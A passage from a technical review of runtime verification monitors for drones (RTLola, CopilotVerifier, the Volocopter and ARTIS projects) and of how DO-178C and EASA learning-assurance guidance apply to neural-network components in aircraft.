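/// Requirement 3
output req_3 @10s := validity_time.aggregate(over: 10s, using: count) >= 1
trigger !req_3 "ADS-B validation overdue"
```

Every ten seconds, the monitor counts the validity timestamps from the last ten seconds and raises an alarm if there are none. A compiler translates the specification into Rust code. The code contains a schedule with a ten-second deadline, a function that evaluates requirement 3 at each deadline, and a place in memory for the result. The compiler adds comments that link each piece to the line of the specification it came from, so a reviewer can trace the requirement from the English text to the code and back.

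Torens and colleagues discuss 16 objectives, which fall roughly into two groups.

| Mostly automatic | Left to people |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements are unambiguous, consistent and verifiable, and follow a standard | Writing the high-level requirements |
| Source code complies with the low-level requirements and traces to them | Translating them into RTLola and labeling each one |
| Source code is verifiable, follows a standard and is accurate | Defining the coding standard |
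| The executable program complies with the low-level requirements | Controlling versions and archiving the compiler |

Most entries in the left column depend on the compiler being correct, and Torens and colleagues leave qualifying the compiler as a tool to future work. In the approach they analyze, people still review and test the generated code in the usual way. The argument for accurate code covers memory and arithmetic overflow but does not show that the program always finishes in time.

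One of their own examples shows why the review matters. The specification computes a bearing error with the formula above, but the Rust line printed for it divides and subtracts in the wrong order. At 2 nautical miles, the specification gives 0.11 radians (6.3 degrees) and the printed code gives −1.47. This may be a slip in preparing the example for publication rather than a compiler fault, but somebody would still have to compare the code with the specification to find it, because a comment linking the two would not reveal it.

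### Proving that the code matches the specification

A computer can make that comparison. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks the C code generated from Copilot specifications. Proving a whole compiler correct usually takes a team several years. CopilotVerifier instead checks each generated program separately, and its developers finished it in just under a year. For each program, it proves three things:

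1. The C program's memory starts with the same values as the streams in the specification.
2. If the two match before a step, they also match after it, whatever the inputs.
3. At every step, both raise the same alarms with the same data.

Together these cover a flight of any length. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. CopilotVerifier split the proof into 44 small goals, 30 of which were to show that the program never reads or writes outside an array.

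CopilotVerifier found bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. The developers have fixed them. The tool also checked a monitor that warns when an unmanned aircraft gets too close to other traffic, and proved its main goal in less than a second.

CopilotVerifier is that fast partly because, by default, it does not model what operations on decimal numbers do. Instead, it proves that the C code applies the same operations in the same order as the specification. The proof can therefore succeed even when rounding or division by zero makes the result wrong in both the specification and the code. The proof also relies on compiling the C code with Clang at its lowest optimization setting, so a team that uses other settings for the flight version has to trust that they preserve the program's behavior.

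NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. In addition to the proofs, the team ran randomized tests for crashes and measured time and memory use.

### When the specification is wrong

CopilotVerifier does not check whether the specification is right, which Scott and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The published ADS-B example shows that this problem is serious. Its bearing check has a reversed comparison, so the alarm goes off when the error is small. The example also compares a range in meters with a limit in nautical miles, and an angle in radians with a limit in degrees. It has no input from the second sensor, so it cannot compare two bearings. RTLola's automatic checks would not catch the unit errors, because they handle all these quantities simply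 as decimal numbers.

The translation of requirement 3 has a subtler flaw. The monitor checks separate ten-second windows. If one validation comes 0.1 seconds into the first window and the next comes 9.9 seconds into the second, no alarm sounds because each window contains a validation, even though the two are 19.8 seconds apart. At a closing speed of 600 knots, the aircraft come 3.3 nautical miles closer in that time. DO-178C covers this translation step with an objective that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones, but that objective is not among the 16 that Torens and colleagues discuss.

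The alternative to a formal specification is usually handwritten code, which can contain the same mistakes and make them harder to find. Schirmer and colleagues compare the two for a rule that the altimeter must show three rising readings in a row within a second of a command to climb. The RTLola version takes 6 lines, which are much easier to check than the 41 lines of handwritten code. The handwritten version appears to contain an error that they do not mention. It overwrites its record of the climb with each new reading, so it raises a false alarm if the aircraft climbs promptly and then levels off before the second is up.

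Short specifications still need testing against the original English requirement, preferably by someone who did not write them. Almost any ordinary input would expose the reversed comparison, but the flaw in requirement 3 could easily go unnoticed in testing because the monitor detects a gap only if it spans a whole window. If a tester introduces a 12-second gap at a random moment, the monitor has a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Changing one number in the specification, so that the monitor evaluates the same ten-second window every second, would catch every gap longer than 11 seconds.

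## Using monitors from log files to flight tests

Engineers can find many mistakes in a monitor by running it on recorded data, long before it flies. At Volocopter, Baumeister and colleagues used four test environments, each closer to real operation than the one before. A part tested "in the loop" exchanges data with a simulation or a replay while it runs.

| Environment | What is real | What is simulated or missing | Faults that tend to show first |
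|---|---|---|---|
| Log-file analysis | Data from earlier flights | Live timing | Wrong formulas, thresholds and default values |
| Software in the loop | The program, running live | Flight computer, aircraft, sensors, weather | Events in an unexpected order, late or missing messages |
| Hardware in the loop | The program on the computer that will fly | Aircraft, sensors, weather | Missed deadlines, too little memory, programs that slow each other down |
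| Flight test | Aircraft, ground station, radio link, weather | Failures too rare or dangerous to provoke | Radio dropouts, vibration, reflected GPS signals |

Engineers test a new component and its monitor together, from log files to flight tests. They have to check the monitor that checks the component, because an alarm may come from a mistake in the specification or garbled data as well as from a fault in the component. Log files help separate these causes because engineers can pick recordings in which they already know whether the specified property holds.

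A monitor that works on log files can fail on a running system. One of Volocopter's monitors checks that each message from a remote-control computer has a number one higher than the last. The first message has no predecessor, so the specification uses −1 as the previous number, which means the first message must be number 0. This works on a log that starts at message 0. But if the monitor connects to a system that is already running and first receives message 4,187, it reports a false violation.

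Tests on the flight hardware also show whether a monitor disturbs the system it observes. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2017) ran monitors on the flight computer of the German Aerospace Center's ARTIS research drones, on the same processor as the control software. The control software still ran 50 times a second with three monitors running. When the monitors processed 100 inputs in a burst, the average rates rose by at most 0.3 per second. However, an average can hide an occasional late cycle, which matters more to flight control than a small shift in the mean.

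Replaying a recorded flight works well for a monitor that only reports. If an alarm is supposed to end the flight, the recording no longer applies after the alarm, so engineers need a simulation that responds to it. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a cargo gyrocopter that cuts its engine when it crosses a geofence, the boundary of its permitted area, and descends on its freely turning rotor. The design allowed 1,200 meters for the descent, but in strong wind some simulated aircraft came down beyond that. The monitor had worked correctly, but the distance in the requirement was too short. The simulator was not a qualified tool, so engineers would have to check such results by hand.

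### The Volocopter project

Over three years, Volocopter, CISPA and the German Aerospace Center wrote monitors in RTLola, the stream language described earlier, and tried to use them throughout development instead of in a single experiment. Finkbeiner (2021), in *RTLola*, dates the project to 2020. The three organizations planned four uses for the monitors.

| Use | How the monitor works | What the team tried |
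|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Engineers write it alongside the component and give it access to internal data. | Flight-phase detector |
| Validation | Engineers write it independently, and it sees only inputs and outputs. | Remote-control system |
| Before and after flight | It checks that components work before takeoff, and afterward looks for irregularities that nobody noticed in flight. | Battery level, voltage drops, disagreement between sensors, acceleration limits |
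| In flight | It reports to the remote pilot. | Flight-phase detector, geofence, detect-and-avoid sensor check |

The project's name for the second use is confusing, because ARP4754B would call it verification. Here the product was another company's remote-control system, which receives flight commands from several sources and selects the one the drone should follow. If a remote-control computer loses its main controller, it must switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds. The monitor starts a timer when the connection drops and cancels it if the computer switches or both controllers are lost. If the timer runs out, the monitor reports a violation.

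The published specification does not cancel the timer if the main connection comes back, so a 50-millisecond dropout with no switch counts as a violation. This may be intended, but someone has to decide whether such a dropout should count.

The geofence monitor estimates how long the drone will take to reach the boundary, so the pilot gets a warning before the drone crosses it. The detect-and-avoid monitor compares readings from sensors that report at different rates, using the most recent value from each. Volocopter kept the specification for the pre-flight and post-flight checks confidential because it reveals too much about the aircraft.

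The team first tested the specifications on log files and refined the requirements before further testing. Each monitor ran in at least two of the four environments, but some never reached a flight test. The flight-phase detector ran in all four. Schirmer reports that the geofence monitor's time estimate was also tested in flight.

The test aircraft was the VoloDrone, a highly automated cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms and fly 40 kilometers. The flight-phase and geofence monitors ran in the ground station and reported to the remote pilot, but could not command the drone. Baumeister and colleagues give no figures for faults found or false alarms, so the project shows that a company can fit monitors into its development process, but not how much they improve safety or reduce costs.

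### How the flight-phase detector works

The detector divides a flight into phases, such as standing on the ground with the rotors turning. This version has two rotors and simplified names:

```
input speed : Int64
input rotor : UInt8
output speed_1 eval when rotor == 1 with abs(speed)
output speed_2 eval when rotor == 2 with abs(speed)
output turning_now := avg(speed_1.hold(or: 0), speed_2.hold(or: 0)) > min_speed
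output turning @1s := turning_now.aggregate(over: 1s, using: avg, or: 0.0) > min_share
output ready_on_ground := !take_off && !landed && turning && !flying_speed
```

Each message contains a rotor's number and speed. The monitor sorts the messages by rotor and ignores the direction of rotation. It then averages the latest speeds and checks whether the average is above a minimum. Once a second, it calculates what share of the checks in the last second passed and compares that share with another threshold. The last line combines the result with flags for takeoff, landing and flying speed.

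The detector uses a share instead of raw flags because its sensors report at different rates. If it compared raw flags, it might combine a new reading from one sensor with an old one from another, and a single noisy reading could change the phase.

This method makes the detector slower. For example, it might require the answers to be yes for more than 90 percent of a second. If the rotors start just after one of the once-a-second checks, the detector recognizes the change at the next check, almost a full second later. If they start half a second before a check, only 50 percent of the answers are yes at that check, so the detector recognizes the change at the following one, 1.5 seconds after the rotors start. The delay is always between 0.9 and 1.9 seconds, which is fine for dividing up a log but slow for an emergency response.

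The detector is also a poor check on the rotor sensors themselves. If one sensor goes silent, its last reading stays in the average.

Engineers reading a log look first at stretches where the detector found no phase, because either the drone did something unplanned or the specification lacks a case. On the software and hardware test rigs, the team checked the detector's timing and how it handled data arriving at different rates. During the flight, the monitor checked that the drone was always in a recognized phase.

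### Keeping the specification fixed

Each environment supplied data differently. Log files were text tables, while data from the flying drone came over a network connection in a custom format. If engineers had rewritten the monitor for each environment, the tests on log files would have been evidence about a different program from the one used in flight.

The project's main finding is that the specification can stay the same while a separate layer adapts the data. One part of this layer converts incoming data into the monitor's inputs, and another converts the monitor's verdicts into a form the receiving system can use. Each part handles the data's source or destination separately from its format, so a team can switch from a file to a network connection without changing how the layer reads GPS messages. Engineers could write new conversions without knowing the monitor's internal workings.

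When the monitor starts, the layer checks that the incoming data contain a match for every input in the specification. This detects missing fields but not changes in a field's meaning. If a new altimeter reports feet instead of meters under the same field name, the check still passes.

Baumeister and colleagues insist that the specification stay unchanged after log-file analysis, because the results apply only to the version the team tested. If an engineer raises a threshold to reduce false alarms on the flight hardware, the new version may miss a violation that the old one caught. The team then has to repeat the log-file analysis, followed by the later tests. A new network protocol requires tests of the conversion code and the assembled monitor, but it gives no reason to doubt the formulas.

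The rule gives a team in a hurry a reason to leave a poor threshold alone. It is also hard to follow strictly, because most timing behavior becomes apparent only after log-file analysis. Baumeister and colleagues report that their specifications stayed stable, but that is one project's experience, and they do not say how many revisions they made. A correct monitor can also miss a violation if the conversion layer drops messages, so a monitor that protects a flight function would presumably need a conversion layer at the same assurance level.

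### From ARTIS to a 29-gram drone

The Volocopter work grew out of a collaboration with the German Aerospace Center that began in 2015. Adolf and colleagues spent about a year interviewing the center's engineers and turning their answers into specifications for the ARTIS drones. These specifications checked for sudden jumps in GPS position, detected flight phases and tracked the mission-planning software. The monitors could process logs of simulated flights up to 15 minutes long within seconds, but they did not progress beyond the hardware test rig.

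In 2020, Baumeister and colleagues put monitors for the research helicopter superARTIS on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The chip shares no processor time or memory with the control software, so the monitors cannot slow that software down. The team replayed old flight logs through a computer identical to the helicopter's.

The monitor detected all 12 geofence crossings in one recorded mission. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A monitor that misses one crossing in five would still catch all 12 about 7 percent of the time. The researchers also replayed data from an aircraft they had pushed by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected signals caused GPS speed errors of up to 1.5 meters per second. The monitor reported 113 GPS violations and 36 disagreements between GPS and the motion sensors. Many of these reports had the same cause, and nobody had counted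 the faults independently, so the totals do not show how many faults the monitor missed.

The paper describes a flight test as scheduled, but Schirmer, who integrated the chip, reports that it flew on superARTIS. In this respect, the ARTIS work went further than the VoloDrone test, where the monitors stayed on the ground and depended on the radio link.

Since the Volocopter project, researchers have worked on making monitors easier to integrate. Schirmer describes a tool that writes the conversion code for drones whose programs communicate through the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. The team used it on a 15.5-kilogram drone to check a learned component that detects people, and froze the generated code after ground tests so that it could not change before the flight. Baumeister and colleagues' 2025 tutorial, published under the Volocopter grant, uses a detect-and-avoid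 monitor as its worked example.

Monitors have also been run on smaller hardware: in *Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources*, Baumeister, Bhaduri and colleagues used the Crazyflie, a 29-gram indoor drone. The monitors shared its microcontroller with the flight software, and the largest needed 33.6 kilobytes of program storage and 3.6 kilobytes of working memory. When the drone crosses its geofence, the system makes it land immediately. Engineers can also now cap the number of streams a monitor creates as it runs, and a rule determines which streams to discard when it reaches the cap. This fixes the memory problem for monitors that track many aircraft, but a safety team would still have to show that discarding a stream is acceptable.

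### What a clean log is worth

A log with no violations shows only that the flight satisfied the properties being monitored. Schirmer describes a flight in which a drone had to visit ten waypoints while staying within 10 meters of its planned path. The drone stayed within that limit for the whole mission, so a monitor for that property alone would have recorded no violations. A second monitor, which checked whether the drone came within 5 meters of each waypoint on time, showed that it reached one waypoint late and never got close enough to the last.

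A property can also hold because nothing tested it. If the main controller never disconnects, the 200-millisecond rule cannot fail, so even a hundred such flights would provide no evidence about the switch. A useful log therefore records how often the condition for each check occurred. If a team cuts the connection 30 times and the computer switches in time every time, the team can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 10 percent.

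Even for a property that applies all the time, the 3/T rule limits what engineers can conclude from hours without an alarm, and those conclusions apply only to conditions like those of the test flights.

The specification may also be wrong. Schirmer examined ten specifications that engineers had tested on logs and in simulations and believed to be correct. For each, Schirmer added statements that the outputs should always satisfy, and a tool searched for inputs that would break them. This revealed errors in four of the ten. One was meant to warn of low fuel but calculated

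(starting fuel − current fuel) / starting fuel,

which is the share used, not the share left. The specification that Adolf and colleagues published contains nearly the same formula. With a full tank the result is zero, so the warnings for 50, 25 and 10 percent all appear at the first reading. Each warning appears only once, so the operator would get none when the fuel actually ran low.

Engineers can guard against such errors by testing the monitor on data that contain a known violation. If it raises the right alarm on those data and no alarm on a clean flight, that is much better evidence that the monitor works than the absence of alarms alone.

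### Monitor results in a compliance case

Baumeister and colleagues write that a company can submit the monitor's report on the remote-control system to the authority as evidence. Schirmer also sees a role for log analysis in certification. Neither describes an authority accepting such evidence, so an applicant would need to agree on its use with the authority during planning.

A monitor is easiest to use in a requirements-based test. For the 200-millisecond rule, testers would still derive the cases from the requirement. The cases would cover cutting the main connection in each operating mode, cutting both connections, and restoring the main one just before the deadline. The monitor would check whether each case passed, which is more reliable than a person reading timestamps. The team would record the versions of the component, the specification and the conversion layer with each result.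 If nobody checked the monitor's results, it would need to be qualified as a tool.

A monitor that reads only inputs and outputs cannot show which code ran, so the team has to measure structural coverage separately during the same tests. An ordinary flight does not replace those tests, because nobody chose its inputs to exercise particular requirements. A flight log is more useful for validation, where the team can use it to check an assumption against real conditions. For example, if the requirements assume at least ten GPS readings every three seconds, a monitor can show how often that was true over the city where the aircraft will operate.

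## Why learned components do not fit the existing standards

Testers can write cases for a 200-millisecond switchover because an engineer has already specified that time. Engineers cannot specify what a runway looks like to a camera in the same way, so developers train a neural network on examples for such tasks. The existing standards do not clearly cover the resulting network.

### Frozen components and components that keep learning

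The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Developers train a learned component before approval and then freeze it, so the version that flies is the one they tested. They can use data collected in service to train a replacement, but the replacement needs its own safety assurance.

A component that learns in flight keeps changing, so nobody can examine every version of it. The evidence would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA thinks may require new regulations. The agency treats such systems as a lower-priority research topic, so the certification debate is mostly about frozen networks, which do not learn in flight.

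### Determinism and predictability

A frozen network is a fixed calculation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector for the autonomous-flight company Xwing and covers only networks that always give the same output for the same input. Engineers still have to preserve this property on the flight computer, because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

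*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that trained networks violate DO-178C's assumption of determinism, which it explains as the same input producing the same output. But a frozen network satisfies that assumption. The paper also quotes a study by EASA and the company Daedalean, which makes the different point that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The FAA's roadmap also mixes the two ideas, describing learned AI as fixed and deterministic but later mentioning AI's "stochastic nature".

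The main difficulty is predicting how a network will respond to a new image. A frozen network gives the same answer each time engineers repeat a test, but that tells them little about its answer to the next image. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) calls a network's outputs "neither random nor unpredictable" because they follow patterns in the training data. That is fair for images that resemble the training data, but for other images engineers may have no way to know the answer without running the network.

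### The original gap analysis

Two industry reports describe the problem. AVSI, an aerospace research institute, published its *AFE 87 Final Report* in 2020. SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, written jointly with EUROCAE, in 2021. The joint committee reviewed the standards for systems, software and hardware to see whether they were compatible with machine learning.

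According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the 2021 statement, the standards do not cover functions defined by data. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behavior that is hard to find with ordinary verification, and a network's behavior is hard to explain. Conventional systems connected to a network must also handle outputs whose quality can be expressed only as a probability. Both reports concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own.

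The case for that conclusion has five premises, which are easier to examine with a small example. Suppose a network receives a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels from a landing airplane and computes a score. A positive score means that the picture contains a runway. The network has 20 neurons. Each multiplies the 10,000 brightness values by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The score is a weighted sum of those 20 numbers plus another constant. Training sets

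20 × 10,000 + 20 + 20 + 1 = 200,041 numbers.

### Examples take the place of a specification

An engineer can write a high-level requirement for this network in English, such as "detect the runway from 3 nautical miles away in daylight". Engineers would normally then refine it until someone could write code from it. NASA researcher Goodloe calls the result an "actionable specification" in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, and doubts that anyone could write one for recognizing a hummingbird. Runways pose the same problem. Developers have thousands of labeled pictures, but the labels give the right answer only for those pictures.

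Some networks, however, replace a function that engineers already know how to specify. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) use simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that takes its advice from a precomputed table. Even a heavily reduced table for the drone version takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. They therefore train a network to reproduce the table and compare the two at every entry. The best networks get at least 97 percent of entries right, and a small table overrides the network for the rest.

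This premise therefore applies to only some learned components, including those used for perception, where no such table exists. With 256 shades per pixel, the small network could receive about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different pictures. Even in the collision-avoidance example, the comparison covers only the points in the table, not the positions between them.

### No requirement explains a particular weight

Suppose one weight in the seventh neuron is −0.013. No engineer chose that number, and no low-level requirement specifies it. The neuron's position has no meaning either, since developers could rearrange the 20 neurons in 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) ways without changing any score. Training again from a different random start would produce other weights that might work equally well.

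*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes treating the trained network as the low-level requirements, much as DO-331 allows for control diagrams. Programmers would then write code that performs the network's arithmetic and verify it like any other code. The FAA similarly calls the implementation of a trained model "entirely traditional", and *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) assigns this step to conventional processes.

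They are right about the code, but moving a network to a flight computer often means storing its weights with fewer digits or merging layers. These changes can alter its outputs, so the team has to test the converted network again.

But the proposal leaves a gap between the high-level requirements and the network. The team has to show that the network complies with those requirements, and nobody can do that by reading its 200,041 numbers. If the network has come to rely on the white stripes at the start of a runway, it contains something like a derived requirement that runways have stripes. Safety specialists would normally review such a requirement, but here they may not know it exists.

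Treating the weights as a configuration file, like the one that could hold the spoilers' 72-knot threshold, does not help, because the team would have to verify all the behavior the file produces. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network.

### Traceability stops at the training data

Developers can usefully trace requirements to pictures. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tagged 552 pictures of airport signs with the requirements they served, such as covering fog or dusk. In the published table, the time-of-day tags add up to 552 but the weather tags to only 480, so 72 pictures seem to have no weather tag.

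The traceability links do not extend from the training pictures to the weights. Durand and colleagues trained their runway detector for about 50,000 steps on four pictures at a time, and each step can adjust a huge number of weights, so a finished weight reflects many small corrections. Training also started from weights that other developers had produced with general photo collections that were not gathered to meet an aviation requirement.

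Durand and colleagues reply that the training history may not be critical for certification. They would trace the finished network and a test set its developers never saw, then test the network as a black box, much as engineers qualify hardware. This makes sense because two networks with the same structure and weights behave identically even if their training differed.

The argument then depends heavily on the tests. The test set for the runway detector has 3,488 pictures from nine flights, while the target is at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. By the 3/T rule, supporting that target directly would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Durand and colleagues instead search for failures in simulation and estimate the failure probability from the results. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the target. The accuracy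 of such an estimate depends on how realistic the simulator and the assumed mix of conditions are. Traceability also helps reviewers find functions that nobody asked for, whereas a black-box test reveals such a function only if the test triggers it.

### One picture can run almost all the code

The program for the small network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, followed by a check for whether the total is negative. The same code runs for all 20 neurons, so a single picture that makes some totals positive and others negative runs every line and tests both outcomes of that check. Only the last decision, whether the score is positive, needs a second picture. Since each decision has one condition, two pictures are enough for full MC/DC, and could be even if the weights were random.

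Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage of a neural network. Under DO-178C, coverage only has to expose missing tests and surplus code, but it cannot do that for a network. If the tests omit snow, for example, coverage will not reveal the gap, because the network has no separate lines of code for snow, only weights that it uses for every picture.

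Some researchers count active neurons instead of lines of code. Goodloe considers this measure easy to satisfy but not very meaningful. A few pictures might activate each of the 20 neurons at least once, but the neurons can be active or inactive in 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, each of which gives a different formula for the score.

### A small change in the picture can change the answer

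Let brightness run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, so that neighboring shades differ by about 0.004. Suppose that, near a certain picture, the score changes by 0.01 times the change in any pixel's brightness, upward for some pixels and downward for others. If every pixel shifts by one shade in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4.

A runway picture that scored 0.3 now scores −0.1, and the network reports no runway. A person would hardly see the difference.

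Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its typical effect is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.004, a hundred times smaller. The worst changes therefore usually require an attacker. Durand and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely to affect pictures of an airport, but they would still test small variations that occur in normal operation. Some of these are far from random, since a dirty lens or a low sun changes thousands of pixels together.

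Ordinary programs have sudden changes too. The spoiler logic gives different answers at 71.9 and 72.1 knots, but an engineer chose that threshold and testers know to try both sides of it. Nobody chose the network's boundaries. Goodloe points out that stability near a given picture x₀ is one of the few properties of a network N that engineers can state exactly:

if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀).

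A network is stable around a picture x₀ if every picture x within a distance δ of x₀ gets the same answer. Tools can prove this for small networks, but it is difficult to prove for large ones. Each proof covers only pictures close to one x₀, and the answer they share may still be wrong.

### Why Level D is easier

Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the DO-178C objectives for Level D and concluded that a frozen network could meet all of them. Level D does not require low-level requirements, code reviews or structural coverage. Developers can write the high-level requirements in English and test the network against them, including with abnormal inputs. They can also use ordinary version control for the data and the network.

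The network passes at Level D because that level does not include the objectives the network would have trouble meeting. This is a legitimate reason to pass, since a failure at this level has only minor effects and handwritten code is exempt from the same objectives. But passing at Level D is little evidence that the network would pass at Level C, where those objectives start to apply.

### Two networks at Level C

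In their 2023 study, Dmitriev and colleagues upgraded a Level D system that reads airport signs during taxiing. The Level C version could warn the crew or brake automatically if the airplane was about to cross a holding position without permission. It uses two networks with different structures. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place.

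Of the 23 objectives in the analysis, the team met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the executable program. It used the two-network design to justify the remaining 5, which include objectives for derived requirements, traceability and coverage. The design limits the harm from leaving these objectives unmet.

How well it does so depends on how differently the two networks fail. Both sets of pictures had to cover the same list of conditions, which includes dawn and dusk but not night. The monitor is also fairly tolerant. It divides the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts any result above 0.32. Two equal boxes still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width, since 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, not to meet a safety target.

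Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level of a learned component merely because it belongs to a larger system, so an applicant could not assume that EASA would accept two Level D networks for a Level C function.

Later work has partly returned to Level D. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) adds structured test cases and scores to the earlier analysis. Collins Aerospace went further in practice and agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance for a Level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins had to describe the network, its training data and its operating conditions, and supply test results. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so Collins presumably had correct answers to compare it with, which a runway detector would lack.

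### Present positions

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned components, but it considers the existing guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate because the links between requirements and implementation "are broken". The agency encourages companies to start with less critical functions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns from 2020 and 2021. They expect DO-178C to stay unchanged and a new standard to cover the learning that takes place before it applies.

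*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The FAA published the report in June, but the research ended in September 2024. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that existing standards "may not be adequate", and uses Overarching Properties to build a safety argument for a hypothetical Level A system.

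Christensen and colleagues report in their review that researchers have shown selected learned components can fit conventional processes up to Level C, but that higher levels need methods made for AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that in 2025 the committee writing the new standard had not agreed on even initial guidance for Levels A and B.

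## What regulators and standards bodies propose for learned components

Learning assurance is the main proposal for filling the gap DO-178C leaves around learned components. It consists of planned activities meant to show that a component's data, training and trained model meet their requirements. EASA developed the idea in a 2020 study with Daedalean, a Swiss company working on aircraft vision systems. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* described the result as the first proposed safety guidelines of their kind.

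Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, defines learning assurance in almost the same words as development assurance, except that the errors to find and correct are errors in learning from data. It also requires the component to generalize to data not used in training and to be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

### A second V inside the first

EASA extends the V-model into a W-shaped process for learned components. The first V starts from system requirements, as usual, and covers data collection, training, and verification of the trained model. In the second V, the team turns the verified model into code for the flight computer, tests the code, and then tests the whole component against its requirements. The component then goes through the ordinary system tests under ARP4754B.

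The W applies to a new unit, the "AI/ML constituent", which sits between a system and its items. It contains the learned model and the conventional programs around it. In the glider-spotting camera from the air taxi example, one program might correct the image for lens distortion before it reaches the network, and another might turn the network's output into a bearing. Those two programs follow DO-178C, so only the network needs learning assurance.

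### From the concept of operation to the data

Suppose the glider camera only alerts a remote pilot, and safety specialists class its failure as major, which makes the component Level C. The team uses the concept of operation to work out the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is specified to work. For the camera, that might be visibility of at least 5 kilometers, the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and gliders no more than 2 kilometers away.

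This description has to partly replace the traceability expected of ordinary code. Nobody can trace a network's alert back to a rule, but engineers can establish whether the network was working in conditions that the team had declared and tested. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's newest draft, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. It is a weak proxy, because a network can be wrong even in ordinary conditions.

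Werner, Christensen and colleagues tried out EASA's guidance at the German Aerospace Center and report in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that it gives limited help with deriving the domain. The number of combinations of conditions also grows quickly. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations, and no team can photograph gliders in all of them. Covering every pair of ranges is far easier, because there are only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, but it could miss a network that fails only when haze, snow-covered ground and a low sun occur together. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) addresses this problem.

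The team then writes requirements for the component, such as the share of gliders it must detect, how early it must detect them, and how many false alerts the pilot can tolerate. The team also writes requirements for the data, covering where pictures may come from, how accurate the labels must be, and how many pictures each condition needs. Reviewers can check these requirements much as they check any others, and they can spot a missing condition more easily in a list than in a folder of a million pictures.

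The team then collects and labels the data and divides it into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers use a second set to choose between versions of the network. Machine-learning engineers call this the "validation set", although it has nothing to do with validating requirements. The team holds back the test set until the end. Dividing video frames at random is a common mistake, because neighboring frames are nearly identical and the test set can end up with images that almost match the training images. All frames from one flight should go into the same set.

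### From training to the flight computer

During training, the team records the network's structure, settings and random starting point so that it can reproduce the result. It then tests the trained model on the test set, ideally with a separate score for each condition. It also checks that small changes in a picture do not change the model's answer. Christensen and colleagues add that EASA wants a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new data.

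The second V begins when engineers convert the model to run on the flight computer, which can change its outputs. They therefore specify how far the outputs of the original and converted versions may differ, then run the converted model on the target computer and compare. The team then tests the whole component, including its conventional programs, against its original requirements. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, published in 2026, covers this half of the W for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, and cites work on "semantics preservation", which means keeping the model's behavior intact through conversion.

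### Monitoring in service

EASA puts much of its guidance on monitoring under explainability. It wants a learned system to check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain and its outputs within their specified limits, and to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

Some of these checks are easy. A runtime monitor can calculate the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position, and raise an alarm when the sun drops below 10 degrees. Detecting that a picture is unlike the training pictures is much harder because no sensor measures that, so monitors usually rely on another statistical estimate, which can also be wrong. The aircraft's response to an alarm depends on its fallback design.

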